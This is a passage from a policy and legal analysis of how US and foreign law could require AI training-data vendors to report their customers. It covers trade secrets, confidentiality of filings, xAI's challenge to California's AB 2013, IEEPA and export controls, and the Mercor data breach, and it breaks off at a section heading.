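Under federal law, business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. California's definition is similar, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains.

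A detailed order would usually qualify as a trade secret, but a customer's name often would not. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, so those names are no longer secret. The name of a start-up that has told nobody what it is building might qualify. Other parts of the record, such as the vendor's prices, would be the vendor's own secrets.

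A laboratory's plans remain a trade secret when it describes them to a vendor that has promised confidentiality. They also remain one if the vendor then files them with an authority that must keep them confidential. Publishing them ends the protection permanently, because competitors may use whatever they read. Trade-secret status does not by itself excuse anyone from filing, but it can matter in other ways. For example, the Data Security Program that Dagher would extend leaves trade secrets out of the data it restricts.

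A vendor's promise of confidentiality to its client would not excuse it from a federal reporting requirement. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow a company to disclose what the law requires if it first warns the other party, who can then ask a court to limit the disclosure. If an agreement lacked such a clause, courts would not normally enforce it where doing so would require the vendor to break a valid federal law. A vendor that answered an official's informal questions would be in a weaker position, because no law would have required it to answer. Building relationships between the Commerce Department and vendors, as Hovde suggests, could therefore cause vendors more trouble with their clients than a compulsory form would.

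A federal statute separately shields informants from trade-secret liability if they reveal a secret to a government official, in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A vendor's salesperson could use this protection to tell the government about an illegal sale to a listed laboratory, which helps Dagher's plan to rely on whistleblowers.

### When the government has to pay

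In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered when the government must compensate a company for revealing trade secrets the company had filed with it. Monsanto could sell its pesticides only after registering them with the Environmental Protection Agency, which required health and safety data. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing these data. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the agency could use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and could release much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this was a taking of its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

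The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its decision depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto filed the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so disclosing data filed in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 it knew that the agency might release its data but filed anyway in return for permission to sell. Even for data filed between 1972 and 1978, the Court would not block the law and left Monsanto to claim compensation afterwards.

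A law on vendor reports should therefore specify from the start who may see them. If Congress promised confidentiality in 2027 and opened the files in 2030, the government might owe laboratories money for secrets filed in between. The risk would be smaller if everyone knew in advance that the authority would publish the reports, but it might not disappear, because Monsanto received a licence to sell in return for its data, whereas data vendors need no licence and their clients would receive nothing.

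The Supreme Court has since read the *Monsanto* decision narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that by choosing to sell raisins, farmers had accepted a requirement to hand over part of their crop. The Court replied that Monsanto had received a valuable benefit, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and that selling ordinary produce is not a comparable benefit. A laboratory could argue that buying bookkeeping tasks is not one either. Earlier, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

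These cases are much less help to a laboratory that objects to a confidential filing. Monsanto objected to what the agency would do with the data after receiving it. If the authority keeps Larkspur's orders to itself, Larkspur still has its secret and has lost little that a court could value.

### Keeping filings from the public

A confidential filing is useful to Larkspur only if the authority can refuse to disclose it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, subject to exemptions. One exemption, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

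The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Lower courts ordered the department to release the amounts because the newspaper's opponents had not shown that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The department stopped contesting the case, but a grocers' trade association continued it. The Supreme Court ruled that showing such harm was unnecessary. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

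Orders for training material seem to fit this test well, since vendors and clients already keep them private. The Court did not decide whether information still qualifies without a government assurance of confidentiality, so the law should include one. Congress could also avoid disputes over the test by exempting the reports by name, as it did for banks' reports to FinCEN.

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering whether to release confidential business information should normally notify the company that submitted it, so that the company can object. For vendor reports, that company would be the vendor, even though the secret belongs to the client. A rule should therefore require the authority to notify the client as well.

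The exemption allows an agency to withhold information, and a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, often requires it to. The statute makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets and certain other business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under this statute but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

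The threat of prison does not stop every leak. In 2021 a court sentenced a former senior FinCEN adviser to six months in prison for giving banks' suspicious activity reports to a journalist, under a separate law protecting those reports. A single leaked page could end a laboratory's lead in a new skill, while a leak about one customer may do a bank little harm.

### xAI's challenge to California

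California has gone further than confidential filing. Its law AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover, including who supplied or owns the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, how many data points there are, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The duty falls on developers, so a data vendor would not have to publish its clients' orders.

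xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, shortly before the first deadline. It told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. According to LawAI, the company makes two arguments about its property. One is that forced publication is a taking in itself, and the other is that it defeats the reasonable expectations on which xAI invested.

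On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law for xAI while the case continued. To succeed on its property claim, xAI had to show that the law would make it publish a trade secret. The judge did not find this likely because xAI's arguments were too abstract, and he criticized their "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), so the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, and the constitutional questions are still open.

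The ruling gives supporters of public vendor reports only limited encouragement, because developers can apparently comply with AB 2013 by publishing very little. OpenAI's summary, for example, divides its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A competitor could not tell from this whether OpenAI had just ordered tasks in insurance or in contract law. A public vendor form that listed Larkspur's 2,000 bookkeeping tasks would be far more specific, and Larkspur could tell a judge exactly which secret it had lost. xAI argues in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That seems doubtful for broad groups, but it would be a strong argument about individual orders.

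CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* criticizes the lawsuit because xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. That is a good objection, but it would not work as well for vendor reports. A laboratory that commissions expert tasks has a better claim to secrecy, because it chose what the tasks should teach and paid specialists to write them.

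AB 2013 also applies to systems released as far back as January 2022, before California passed it. The law firm Jones Walker thinks this could help the property claim, since those developers invested without warning that they would have to disclose their data. A vendor law could avoid the problem by covering only contracts signed after it took effect.

### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak about how it builds Grok. It asks the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and wrote the law narrowly to serve that purpose. California replies that the required summaries are factual statements about a product, so a more lenient test should apply.

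Judge Bernal thought an intermediate test was the most suitable. Under it, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood.

His reasoning would be hard to apply to a confidential vendor report, because only officials could read it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between AI models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* likewise defends laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate.

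The Ninth Circuit has also refused to treat every compelled business report as commercial speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court, as quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, was concerned that if writing such beliefs into a company policy made them commercial speech, almost any disclosure required of a business would get weaker protection.

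*Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is a better precedent for vendor reports. Large investment managers must file a quarterly list of their holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One manager objected that its list would reveal its trading strategy. A vendor's order list would reveal a laboratory's plans in much the same way. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commission could require the firm to file its list, but declined to rule on publication because the Commission had not yet decided whether to publish it.

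Keeping disclosures confidential does not defeat every compelled-speech claim, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request. The companies would have had to offer opinions on a sensitive subject, and the court applied strict scrutiny even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

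A vendor form is least open to legal challenge if it asks for facts, such as the customer's name and the number of tasks. A question about whether the material could contribute to a dangerous agent would be easier to challenge. Suspicion reports fall between the two because the vendor has to make a judgement, but factual triggers, such as payment from an undisclosed company, would make the reports easier to defend in court.

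### The break-in at Mercor

The legal protections do little to stop thieves. Hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free tool that many developers use to connect their software to AI models. A group called TeamPCP had compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM relied on, then used it to publish two infected versions of LiteLLM. These were online for only about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and access keys from organisations that installed them.

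Mercor has confirmed very little. It told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. The "thousands" may be uncertain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a security firm's later estimate, which the firm inferred from signs of exposure and said still needed independent checking.

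An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed much more, offering for sale what it described as four terabytes of Mercor's data, allegedly at $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses the hackers' claims and court filings to break this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The gang also published samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. SecurityWeek noted at the time that Mercor had not confirmed the gang's claims.

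The allegation most relevant to vendor reports is that the thieves obtained clients' datasets and information about the clients' secret projects. Nolan attributes this to unconfirmed online reports. The "proprietary information" that Lapsus$ advertised could include client orders, but the description is too vague to tell. Mercor does not appear to have published its investigators' findings.

Clients took the possibility seriously. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Contractors and others also sued, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported at least seven class actions by late April. Mercor calls the allegations speculative. The suits are about personal data, so they are unlikely to show whether any laboratory lost its plans.

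The breach shows that a vendor shared by competing laboratories attracts thieves, who can get in through software the vendor did not write. It is much weaker evidence that order records were stolen. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker compromised LiteLLM again that October, using a key that its makers had exposed in May and failed to cancel.

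The breach also weakens part of the objection. Laboratories already entrust their plans to vendors in far more detail than any form would require, and thieves can already target them there. A government file would hold no tasks, software or interviews, but it would combine information from many vendors, so a competitor might pay more for it than for most of the four terabytes. Government systems can be breached too, as in 2016, when hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and traded on unpublished company results. A file on a few dozen vendors would at least be small enough to keep on a computer with no internet connection.

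### Four ways to protect the clients

The simplest safeguard is to collect less detail. Vendors could report broad categories of work and give sizes as ranges, as AB 2013 allows developers to do for the number of data points. The US government's standard list of occupations has 867 detailed entries in 23 major groups. If vendors reported only the major group, a competitor that saw the report of Larkspur's contract-law order would learn only that Larkspur was buying legal tasks.

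Broad categories would still show that a customer was buying material for many kinds of work, which is the main sign of a general agent. But they would hide some important differences. Bookkeeping clerks and customer-service representatives are in the same major group, so an agent that learned both jobs would look no broader than one that learned either. Ordinary programming, computer security and computer science research also share a group. An authority worried about AI that does AI research would need a separate category for that research, and laboratories would probably guard that information most closely. Broad categories would take almost nothing away from the restriction aim, because for that the authority mainly needs the customer's name.

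Delayed filing would protect a laboratory's plans while they are most valuable. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it and see much of what it has learned. If vendors reported orders six months after delivery, a leaked file would mostly describe skills that the laboratory had already shown or given up on. Investment managers have a similar but shorter delay, filing their holdings up to 45 days after the end of each quarter.

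The authority would learn about a new agent six months late, perhaps after its developer had started using it, and could not use the reports to stop a sale. A regulator could divide the form so that vendors reported the customer's identity immediately and the skills later. The authority would then know promptly that Larkspur had become a large buyer, and could ask for the rest early if it had a good reason. Vendors should file suspicion reports immediately.

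Vendors could instead keep detailed records themselves and show them to inspectors on request. This would avoid creating a central file that thieves could steal, although the Mercor breach shows that the vendors' own copies are not safe. It would serve the restriction aim well, since an inspector who suspected an illegal sale could ask for that customer's contracts and payment records.

This would mostly fail as a detection method, because an inspector would have to know about Larkspur before asking for its records. Inspections could also be slow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished hotels for refusing to show police their guest registers on the spot, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Vendors would probably be entitled to the same chance, except in emergencies.

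The remaining option is for vendors to report to a body outside the government, such as the third-party evaluator that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. It could combine the vendors' filings and alert the authority only when a customer met preset conditions, such as large purchases in ten groups of occupations within a year. Officials would never see most laboratories' orders, so they could not leak them or use them for another purpose.

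This would preserve most of the value for detection if someone had chosen the right conditions. If general agents turned out to need only a few skills, the evaluator might hold the evidence without alerting anyone. Officials could not search the reports for unanticipated patterns, and they might have to take the evaluator's word that nothing had happened. The evaluator would also hold the pooled file, so it would need better security than Mercor had. The paper recommends stronger security for vendors' and developers' datasets, and the same duty should apply to whoever receives the reports.

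Congress would also have to extend the criminal ban on disclosing confidential information in 18 U.S.C. 1905 to the evaluator's staff. The ban mainly covers federal officials, so an employee of a private evaluator who sold Larkspur's order list might break a contract without breaking that statute. Congress would also have to bar the staff from working for a laboratory or vendor for some time after they leave. This would make recruitment harder, because most of the people best able to judge what a set of training tasks could teach a model already work for laboratories and vendors.

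## Which sales and buyers the law can reach

Most US powers over trade apply only when one party is foreign, so the law can reach an American vendor's sale to Alibaba much more easily than its sale to OpenAI. To compare the powers, suppose an American vendor sells 1,000 coding tasks, with the software to run them, to a laboratory in China. It sells the same package to Larkspur, the invented American start-up, and a vendor in India offers a similar package to both buyers.

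| Power | American vendor, Chinese buyer | American vendor, American buyer | Foreign vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Yes, unless the package is exempt information | No | If the buyer is American, with the same exemption |
| Data Security Program | Only if the package holds bulk data about real Americans | No | Mostly no |
| Export controls | If the rules restrict the buyer, the product or its use | Almost never | If the package contains enough American software |
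| Supply-chain rules | No | No | If the vendor has ties to a hostile country and the buyer is American |
| Defense Production Act | Information only | Information only | Information only, from American buyers |

### IEEPA and the foreign party

Once the president has declared an emergency, IEEPA lets him regulate or ban dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities* also lets him require anyone to keep records of such dealings and report on them before, during or after they take place. A Chinese laboratory that buys tasks acquires an interest in them, so the president could ban the sale, require a licence for it, or allow it and demand a report, unless an exemption applies.

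Larkspur's purchase from an American vendor has no foreign party, though a government lawyer might point to a foreign shareholder in Larkspur, since "any interest" is a broad phrase. Even then, the emergency must concern a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and an American start-up's plan to build an office agent does not fit that description well. The vendor may also pay contractors in Kenya or India to write the tasks. By regulating those payments, the authority would learn who wrote the tasks but little about who bought them.

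If Larkspur bought from the Indian vendor instead, the deal would fall under IEEPA because the vendor has an interest in it. The president could then in principle make Larkspur report its Indian orders but not its American ones. A laboratory could therefore avoid attention by buying only from American vendors.

The Commerce Department also has supply-chain rules, known as ICTS, for technology from companies tied to hostile countries. Hovde suggests using them if such a company began supplying data to American developers, because the company could slip in false data to damage their models. The department has rarely used these rules, and Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, counts only two actions since 2019, one against Kaspersky's security software and one on internet-connected cars.

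### Is training data exempt information?

The Berman Amendment of 1988 stopped the president from using IEEPA to block trade in publications, films and "other informational materials". In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to "any information or informational materials", whatever their format, and added CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list of examples. The president may not regulate such trade "directly or indirectly".

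Training data is information in the everyday sense, so a ban on selling it needs a reason why the Berman Amendment's exemption does not apply. Dagher proposes regulating the service of producing new data. He argues that someone who commissions 1,000 new tasks is paying for work, while the amendment protects finished materials.

The Justice Department already reads the exemption this way for personal data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials* limits the exemption to expressive material and excludes anything "not fully created and in existence" on the date of the deal. One of the regulation's examples is a dataset built to a foreign buyer's specifications, which closely resembles a custom order for training tasks.

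*United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) also supports Dagher's argument. In that case, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software to Iranian customers. The court accepted the Treasury's similar rule that the exemption does not protect work still to be created.

A vendor challenging the ban would begin with the wording of the statute, which exempts "any information" and does not include the words "expressive" or "fully created". Congress widened the exemption in 1994, which makes a narrow reading harder to defend. A ban on writing a text for a foreign buyer also looks like an indirect ban on exporting it. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, because stopping companies from doing business with the app would indirectly have stopped the exchange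 of videos. The Ninth Circuit had earlier stated in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc* (OpenJurist), a dispute over Iranian films, that the president lacks authority under IEEPA to regulate informational materials.

The vendor could add that the *Amirnazmi* court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, whereas the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret unclear statutes themselves. The Justice Department replies in *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) that *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate definitions to an agency, and that Congress did so expressly in IEEPA. It adds that the drafting history shows a concern with art, literature and news. The delegation argument is vulnerable because the Berman Amendment limits the president's powers. Congress let him define terms as needed to exercise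 those powers, but a court may be reluctant to let him change the limit himself.

The outcome probably depends on the product. A custom-built environment is the easiest to ban, since it is functional software and does not yet exist when the buyer orders it. A ready-made environment is also functional software, but it already exists when the buyer orders it. A ready-made set of legal memos, each with an expert's explanation of what makes a good answer, would be the hardest to ban because it looks a lot like a textbook.

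Laboratories and vendors could also avoid the law by delaying the contract. A laboratory could tell a vendor in January what it would like to buy but sign only in March, when the tasks are finished, so that they already exist on the date of the deal. Regulators could treat this as evasion, but they would have to distinguish it from cases where a vendor simply guessed what would sell.

A reporting duty might survive even if a court struck down a ban. IEEPA lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign dealings, and the exemption removes only the power to "regulate or prohibit". The government could argue that it may still ask who bought the tasks. Vendors would answer that mandatory reporting is a kind of regulation. If the government won, it could require reports on sales to Chinese buyers even though it could not block those sales.

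### What the Data Security Program covers

The Data Security Program was issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and took effect in April 2025. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the program's rules as "effectively export controls" on Americans' sensitive personal data. American companies may not sell or license such data in bulk to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies with close ties to them. "Bulk" means, for example, the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the biometric data of more than 1,000, or the health records of more than 10,000. A company cannot avoid these limits by splitting a sale, because they apply to the total data it provides to the same buyer over 12 months.

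The program treats contracts with suppliers, employees and investors more leniently. A company may give a Chinese supplier work that involves bulk data if it follows security requirements that limit what the supplier can see. The company must check and log who the parties are, who owns them and what the data is for. It must also have an independent audit each year and keep its records for ten years.

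For outright sales, the program has no such checklist. It forbids a company to "knowingly" sell to a prohibited buyer, which includes cases where the seller should have known, so the threat of punishment makes sellers check. If the buyer is from another foreign country, the contract must forbid it to resell the data to a prohibited buyer, and the seller has 14 days to report any breach it learns of or suspects.

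A seller also has 14 days to report a prohibited offer that it turns down. This duty would be valuable for data vendors, and the cloud rule has no equivalent. If the program had covered training data in 2024 and the reporting duty had been in force, Scale would have had to report ByteDance's offer after turning it down.

But the program leaves out most training data. Section 202.249 excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets of that kind. The customers in Surge's simulated computer shop are invented, and a coding task need not mention anyone. The program would still cover some products. A vendor could not supply a Chinese laboratory with a medical environment built from the real records of 20,000 American patients, even after removing the names, because the program also covers anonymised data.

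Deleting the exclusion alone would not bring in the rest, because the program defines sensitive data as six kinds of personal information. The Justice Department would have to add training material as a new category, with a threshold that counts tasks or dollars instead of people. It would also have to create a separate class for made-to-order work, or vendors could argue that they were supplying a service, which the program permits with security measures. Those measures are meant to keep the foreign party from seeing the data, which makes no sense when that party is buying it. Dagher wants the president to issue a new order first, because the present program carries out an order about personal and government data. Neither a new order nor the Justice Department's changes could remove the Berman Amendment, which only Congress can change.

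The penalties would come from IEEPA, like those in the cloud rule, so a vendor that filled an illegal $5 million order could face a civil fine of up to $10 million, twice the order's value. Under the whistleblower law that Dagher cites, informants receive a share of what the government collects, but only if the penalties exceed $1 million. An informant who exposed the $5 million order could receive between $1 million and $3 million. Someone who exposed a single $400,000 sale would probably get nothing, since the maximum civil fine would be $800,000.

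The more immediate problem is that hardly anyone is running the program. Licata, who helped lead the Justice Department unit responsible for it, wrote in August 2026 that it had been largely inactive since April 2025. The unit's division had lost many staff, and the department had not yet brought a civil case under the program. The administration's 2027 budget request included no money for it, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata is obviously attached to the program, but the missing budget line is a matter of record. Extending the program to training data without money or staff would change little, except for vendors cautious enough to follow the rule without enforcement.

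A 2024 statute also bans data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to China and three other countries. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The statute doesn't cover an invented bookkeeping exercise either, because the exercise contains no personal data.

### When an export needs a licence

The Commerce Department's export regulations apply to American software and to "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The regulations do not depend on a declared emergency. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use.

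A vendor would normally need no licence to sell an imitation spreadsheet program to China, because it is ordinary commercial software. The vendor might need one for an environment that taught an agent to design advanced chips, if the environment contained controlled technical information. Hovde thinks that as models need more advanced material, some datasets may come to contain this kind of information.

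For many companies on the Entity List, vendors need a licence to ship any item the export regulations cover, however ordinary. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was added to the list on those terms in January 2025, so a vendor that has since shipped it a privately sold American environment would appear to have needed a licence. This is an exception to Dagher's claim that "virtually no laws" govern such dealings. Kourabi and Patel state that Surge sells to Z.ai, but they give no dates or products and do not identify the company that signed the contract, so their statement does not show that anyone has broken the law.

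Expert tasks are harder for the law to reach than environments. A contract-law question with a grading rubric is not software, and not obviously technology. The government could argue that it is technology because the laboratory needs it to develop a model, which is a product. If the courts disagreed, a vendor could send Z.ai the written tasks without a licence, but would still need one to send the simulated office in which an agent attempts them.

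The regulations do not cover published information and software, so material that anyone can obtain without restriction is exempt. Mercor could post 1,000 tasks on a public website, and a Chinese laboratory could download them legally. Vendors would gain little from this exemption, since few laboratories would pay for tasks that their competitors can get for free. Vendors might still publish old sets that no longer sell.

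The 2018 statute behind the export regulations also keeps IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, so moving a ban from the Justice Department to the Commerce Department would not settle the dispute over the Berman Amendment. The move would, however, let the government draw on Commerce's decades of experience controlling software when it regulates environments.

Separate rules apply to what Americans do, even when they export nothing. An American generally needs a licence to help a foreign weapons program or China's military intelligence services. Teaching Alibaba's engineers to write better rubrics for a shopping assistant would not normally require one. In 2022 Congress allowed the Commerce Department to extend these rules to civilian intelligence agencies, but the department never fully did so. IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026) reports that members of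 both parties, including McCaul, asked the department that August to use this power. The extension would affect a data vendor only if its customer was working for such an agency.

Export controls almost never apply to a sale to Larkspur. The exception is that giving controlled source code or technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If Larkspur employed an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, this rule could matter for an environment about chip design, but not for one about bookkeeping.

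### Buyers incorporated somewhere else

A rule against selling to Chinese companies has to define which companies count as Chinese. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, and that the sales are legal. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not by itself stop private companies from selling to the companies on it.

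For a year, chip sellers faced a similar question about whether they needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' overseas units. The Biden administration had required one, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule that contained this requirement. It did not make clear whether the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that such sales need a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favours stronger controls, infers that American firms sold chips illicitly in the meantime. It also says that the department had left the licence question open and that the number of chips is unknown. The episode is therefore better evidence of an unclear rule than of widespread lawbreaking. The guidance let buyers keep using chips they already had. Similarly, a vendor that delivered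 environments during such a gap could not get them back.

The Data Security Program has a clearer test. It covers foreign companies that are incorporated in a country of concern or have their main place of business there. It would therefore cover Alibaba's listed parent, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou. The program also covers any foreign company that is at least half owned by such companies, directly or through a chain. Alibaba's wholly owned Singapore subsidiary would be covered, and so would a foreign employee working for it there. If the program covered training data, an Alibaba employee abroad could not avoid the ban by placing an order in his own name.

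The test has gaps that a determined buyer could use. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware counts as American, whoever owns it, unless the attorney general puts it on a list. The test does not automatically cover a Singapore company in which Chinese firms hold 49%, or a start-up owned and run by Chinese citizens living in Singapore, although excluding the start-up may be right if its owners have really left China. The program bans deals meant to evade it, including sales through a company that the seller should recognise as a front, but enforcing that ban depends on someone detecting the deals.

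Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. The Commerce Department then extended it to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, a vendor can sell ordinary software to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed laboratory unless the vendor knows that the parent will receive the software.

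A foreign delivery address is weak evidence of evasion. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* repeats a Financial Times report, based on two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. A vendor asked to deliver to Malaysia could be dealing openly with Alibaba. It would need to ask who controls the model, since the address would show only where the computers are.

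### Sales between American companies

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps the US government secure supplies for national defence, lets the president demand information from American companies, whether or not a foreign party is involved. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the Commerce Department, which also ran a pilot survey. That September the department proposed a standing rule that would have made developers report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

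The department would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. The topics included security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. They did not specifically include purchases of training data. Data vendors would have had nothing to report unless they trained huge models themselves. The department expected at most 15 companies to meet the threshold.

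The proposal carried out the Biden order on AI that Trump later revoked, and the department does not appear to have finalised it. The statute did not change, so a president could try again and include vendors.

Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that Congress meant the act for studying defence suppliers, not for permanent reporting by AI companies. That objection would be stronger for Larkspur's bookkeeping tasks than for a model that might help build weapons. A single survey would be legally safer. The Commerce Department regularly sends compulsory surveys to industries under this power, and in 2024 it used one to study the supply of older types of chips. The department could ask every American data vendor to list last year's customers and the skills each order covered. The act also protects answers that companies ask to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would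 harm national defence.

A survey would show officials the market on one date. They would need to repeat it to notice a new company buying material for ten kinds of office work, and repeating it more regularly would make it more like the permanent duty that critics object to. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years. A lasting system for detecting general agents would therefore need its own statute, which could cover domestic sales without a declared emergency or a link to defence.

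State AI laws put their duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Later reinforcement learning, such as practice on office tasks, counts toward that total. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. Neither law requires vendors to identify their customers, and a start-up that improved someone else's open model with a modest amount of training might not be covered.

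### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates training data by placing duties on those who offer the finished model. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document where its training data came from and how it was selected, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The developer must also publish a summary of the data, which can describe privately obtained datasets in general terms. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

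For models offered in Europe, these rules reach all the sales in the table at the start of this section, whatever the nationality of the vendor or developer. OpenAI would have to document tasks it bought from Surge, and Alibaba those it bought from an Indian company. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or of learning that it will. The AI Office could combine this notice with the documentation to learn who is training a large agent and for which jobs. It would have no such power over a company that kept its agent out of Europe. The documentation also need not list individual orders.

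China restricts data according to what it contains and whether it is leaving the country. Companies need official approval to send "important data" abroad, and the Federal Register notice describes that category as vaguely defined. According to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026), a technical committee turned the category into a national classification standard in 2024 and also issued standards on AI training data and annotation. In September 2025 Chinese regulators penalised the fashion company Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval, so they do not treat transfers within a corporate group as harmless.

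China may now go further by limiting transfers of training data abroad and stopping foreigners from downloading the most advanced Chinese models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry has consulted leading companies about both measures. The evidence is thin. According to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate response from the ministry or the companies.

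Although such limits would not stop Chinese laboratories from importing American environments, they could disrupt custom orders, because a laboratory that wants tasks suited to its model usually has to show the vendor examples of the model's failures. If the Chinese government counted those examples as protected training data, Alibaba might need government permission to place the kind of order that Dagher wants the United States to ban.

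## Foreign suppliers, in-house production and intermediaries

A US requirement that data vendors identify their customers and report end uses would not cover data that a laboratory buys from foreign vendors or produces itself. The authority would also receive misleading reports whenever a vendor recorded an intermediary as the customer. Nobody appears to have measured how much data laboratories obtain in these ways, so any estimate of what the requirement would miss has to combine scattered market facts with guesswork.

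### Vendors outside the United States

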